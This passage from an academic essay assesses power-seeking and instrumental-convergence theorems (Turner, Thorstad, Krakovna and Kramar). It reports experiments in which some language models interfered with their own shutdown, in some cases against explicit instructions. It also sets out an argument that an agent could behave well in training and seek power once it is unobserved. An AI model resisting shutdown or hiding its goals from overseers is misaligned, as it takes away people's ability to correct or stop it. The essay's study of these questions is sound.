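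Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on the list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's claim is weaker than the one they reject. He thinks that random goals favour preservation in many decisions, but accepts that in others an agent will do best by changing its goals.

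Even a bias toward a choice may not make that choice likely. Gallow compares this with asking someone to pick a number between one and a billion. People like round numbers, so they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either. Similarly, a machine could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be very unlikely to do either.

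### Dreamland

Gallow's results depend on how we describe outcomes, and the shutdown theorem depends on how we count states, as with the robot arm with 100 shutdown positions. Thorstad exploits this by replacing the single shutdown state with a region he calls Dreamland. A machine in Dreamland can move freely among many states but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep.

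Suppose a machine could stay for ever in any of six states, the four in Dreamland and two others. If all six rewards are different, a patient machine does best by staying in Dreamland in two thirds of the ways to distribute them. Turner and colleagues concluded from this kind of count that machines would tend to avoid shutdown. By the same reasoning, we should expect most machines to go to Dreamland and stay there.

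Thorstad thinks his opponents then face a dilemma. If they accept the conclusion, the problem has an easy solution, because developers can tell their machines about Dreamland. If they reply that an intelligent machine would regard the sheep-counting states as much the same, they are no longer relying on the number of states, and they need another reason to think that a machine would value being switched off less than the alternatives.

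He is quite sympathetic to the second reply, which seems right. A machine whose goal is to calculate pi has no reason to choose an option because it offers a thousand varieties of sheep. But it avoids both shutdown and Dreamland because of that goal, and we can work that out without counting anything.

Dreamland is much less promising as a safety measure. Even if the count were a good guide, a third of the goals in the first example would favour a state outside Dreamland, and machines with those goals would have a reason to resist being sent in. A larger Dreamland would reduce the number of such machines only if machines cared about the differences between its states.

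### What the agent might have wanted

Thorstad also objects that reshuffling an agent's values tells us little about the agent. A machine acts on the values it has. If those values favour shutting down, the machine doesn't become more likely to stay on just because most reshufflings of them would favour staying on.

The count might still be informative if a machine could easily have ended up with any of the reshuffled values. We would then expect many machines to have dangerous goals, and one willing to shut down would be a lucky exception. Thorstad tests this idea on himself. He could help an old lady cross the road or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one.

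If Thorstad could also blackmail or murder her, there would be 24 ways to assign four different values to the four outcomes, and helping her would be best in only 6. A crime would be best in the other three quarters, up from half when robbery was the only crime available. But having more crimes to choose from does not make him any more likely to have turned out a criminal.

This is a strong objection to treating the count as a probability. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) comes close to treating it as one when he suggests that, because most goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". That follows only if the way we make agents gives them something like a random sample of goals.

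Thorstad called this problem designer neutrality in an earlier version of his paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build machines, but we want to know what will happen given the choices those people make. He says the theorems show at most that designers should exercise some judgement.

But the objection doesn't show that machines will have good values. Thorstad's upbringing and other influences reliably produce people who dislike robbery, so he could not easily have become a robber. We can say the same about a machine only if its training is similarly reliable. He expects that a superintelligent machine would need far less than perfect training to learn that disempowering humanity is worse than shutting down. But a machine could learn that people think this without caring about it itself, so he also needs evidence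 about how training affects a machine's goals.

### Procedures that can be redirected

Two later papers try to bring the mathematics closer to trained machines. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents behave optimally. It considers any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a decision. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if we can reshuffle any setting that makes it favour A into one that makes it favour B. If there are n ways of doing this, and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

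In their version of the Pac-Man example, the player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and eat either a cherry or an apple. If death has the highest value, we can swap that value with the cherry's or the apple's, so every setting that leads to death has two counterparts that lead to survival. This result puts a lower limit on the size of the majority, which the original theorems didn't determine.

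The same reasoning applies to a player who always chooses the *worst* outcome, since swapping the values also changes which outcome is worst. It also applies to a player who picks one of the three outcomes at random, because he survives two times out of three whatever their values. It doesn't apply to a player who always runs into the ghost.

This result is impressively general, but the random player shows how much it differs from instrumental convergence. He usually survives because two of the three outcomes involve survival, and he would survive just as often if survival were useless to him. The theorem applies whether or not an agent treats power as a means to its ends, so it doesn't by itself show that an agent does.

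#### Capable training methods

Turner and Tadepalli focus mainly on the case where the procedure is a training method. They discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. An early system called DQN never learned to leave the first room. Changing the value of the treasures made no difference, so nobody could redirect it to the rest of the temple.

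An agent that explores better is easier to redirect by changing its rewards. In a simplified version of Turner and Tadepalli's example, such an agent can finish the game with either a key from the first room or a sword from another. It stays in the first room if the key is worth more, and leaves if we swap the two values. Turner and Tadepalli infer that more capable training methods will tend to be more retargetable. They speculate that once these methods are good enough, most reward functions will produce agents that seek power in the real world.

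The first part of this is plausible. An agent that can't learn to prevent its own shutdown won't do so under any reward function, so the harmlessness of weak systems is poor evidence about stronger ones. But developers want retargetable methods because they want to choose what their machines do. A method flexible enough to produce many dangerous agents can also produce safe ones, and developers don't choose reward functions by reshuffling them. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results don't prove that anyone will build dangerous agents, and they list a machine aligned with human interests as one case that is no cause for concern.

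They also warn in a footnote that a reward function may not describe what a trained agent wants, citing Turner's essay from the same year, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Rewards adjust the agent's neural network during training and so affect how it will behave elsewhere, but they don't ensure that it will keep pursuing reward in unfamiliar situations. *The Veto Variable* treats this as a general warning against using theorems about optimal agents to infer how trained agents will behave. Turner's essay therefore limits what we can conclude from his own theorems, including the bold claim in his thesis.

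### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, allow for a trained agent to have a goal other than its reward. They assume that the agent learns a goal for which everything it did in training would have been optimal, and several goals usually meet this condition.

Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end were both consistent with the agent's training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

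Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down. Suppose a delivery robot that has trained only in a warehouse is sent to an unfamiliar town, where it can switch itself off for the first time. The town has nine places that the robot could stay in or keep returning to. Some goals that fit its training make switching off the best choice. For each of these, we can swap the reward for being off with the reward for one of the nine places. None of those rewards affected what the robot did in the warehouse, so the new goal fits its training equally well, but it favours staying on. Each goal that favours switching off therefore has nine counterparts that favour staying on, so at least nine tenths of the goals that fit the training favour staying on. With n such places, the fraction is at least n/(n + 1).

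Two assumptions in Krakovna and Kramar's model also make the agent more likely to stay on. The first is that the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model an agent that has shut down keeps receiving the same reward forever. Suppose the shutdown reward is 10, and the agent could instead stay in a room worth 1 at every step. If γ is 0.95, staying in the room is worth 20 in total, so the agent stays on even though the shutdown reward is ten times the room's reward per step. The second assumption is that rewards are never negative. If every room had a negative reward, the agent could avoid further losses by shutting down.

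The most important assumption is that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Suppose a cleaning robot has trained in a thousand houses without breaking any furniture. A goal that rewards breaking furniture only in the next, unfamiliar house would fit that training perfectly, but nobody would expect the robot to learn it. Training presumably favours goals that treat similar houses in similar ways, which makes some of the goals that fit much more likely than others. The favoured goals could still be bad, as in CoinRun, but we can't find out how likely they are by reshuffling rewards.

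The theorem also requires that the agent has never experienced shutdown in training and can't return from the new situation to any familiar one. If the delivery robot had practised switching off in the warehouse, its training would have limited the value it could place on being off, and the result would no longer apply. Practice wouldn't necessarily make the robot safe, because it might still behave differently in the town.

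Krakovna and Kramar establish that good behavior in training is compatible with many goals that favor avoiding shutdown. Their result improves on the original theorems because it doesn't require the agent to want its training reward. But it only partly answers Thorstad, who asked how likely a machine was to acquire the reshuffled values, because they assume that all values compatible with the training behavior are equally likely. *The Veto Variable* similarly objects that they replace the assumption of optimality with another idealization instead of removing the need for one. Krakovna and Kramar describe their assumptions as simplifying and call for research on how likely they are to hold.

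#### Could training favour power-seeking?

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers an argument that doesn't treat the learned goal as a random draw. Suppose that partway through training, an agent has an ambitious goal that its developers didn't intend. It knows that they will penalize bad behavior, so it behaves well and earns high rewards. The rewards strengthen the goal that led it to behave well. After training, if the agent realizes that nobody is correcting it any more, it can seek power more directly.

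This is more useful for forecasting, because it gives a reason why training might preserve a dangerous goal that an agent already has. But an agent that behaved well because it cared about people would earn the same rewards, and training would strengthen its goal too. To conclude that dangerous goals will be common, we also need to know how often they arise and whether training favors them over harmless goals that produce the same behavior.

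### Evidence from AI systems

Experiments could help to fill this gap, but many of the clearest ones show a machine with the wrong goal rather than machines with different goals pursuing the same means. The CoinRun agent learned to reach the end of the level, which is not a general-purpose means. The agent that collected keys comes closer, but it pursued them as an end in themselves, and keys are useful only if there is something to unlock.

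Thorstad describes another agent that learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful. In a new environment it kept harvesting at the same rate and caused deforestation. Harvesting trees was the agent's task, so its behavior only resembles the resource acquisition that Omohundro predicted. An agent that harvested trees as a means to some other goal would be evidence for convergence.

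Tests of language models are more relevant because they involve shutdown. In 2025, the non-profit Palisade Research gave several models a series of simple math problems and warned them partway through that their computer would be shut down if they continued. Although nobody had given the models survival as a goal, some of them sometimes interfered with the shutdown and carried on with the problems.

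Researchers at Google DeepMind examined the same set-up later that year and proposed a more ordinary explanation. The models were told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it wasn't clear which took priority. One model's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade later reported that some models still sometimes resisted when their instructions explicitly forbade it, and that the wording and position of the instructions affected how often they resisted.

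The DeepMind explanation is partly compatible with instrumental convergence. A model that stays on to finish its task treats survival as a means, much as Omohundro's chess robot does. But the explanation also suggests that the models valued staying on only as long as they thought the task mattered more than the shutdown. That is good evidence against a fixed desire to survive, at least in those models. Resistance despite clear instructions is more worrying, though the models could be following instructions badly, imitating something in the training text, or reasoning about what would help finish the task.

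Because all the models had the same task, these tests also can't show that a wide range of goals leads to the same behavior. A better experiment would give one model many tasks and keep everything else the same, including the clarity of its instructions. Staying on would help with some tasks, make no difference in others because another system was ready to take over, and in a few, shutting down would be the best way to succeed. If the model resisted shutdown only where staying on helped, and did so across many unrelated tasks, that would be strong evidence that it was treating survival as a general-purpose means. If it resisted just as often where shutting down would help, its behavior would need some other explanation.
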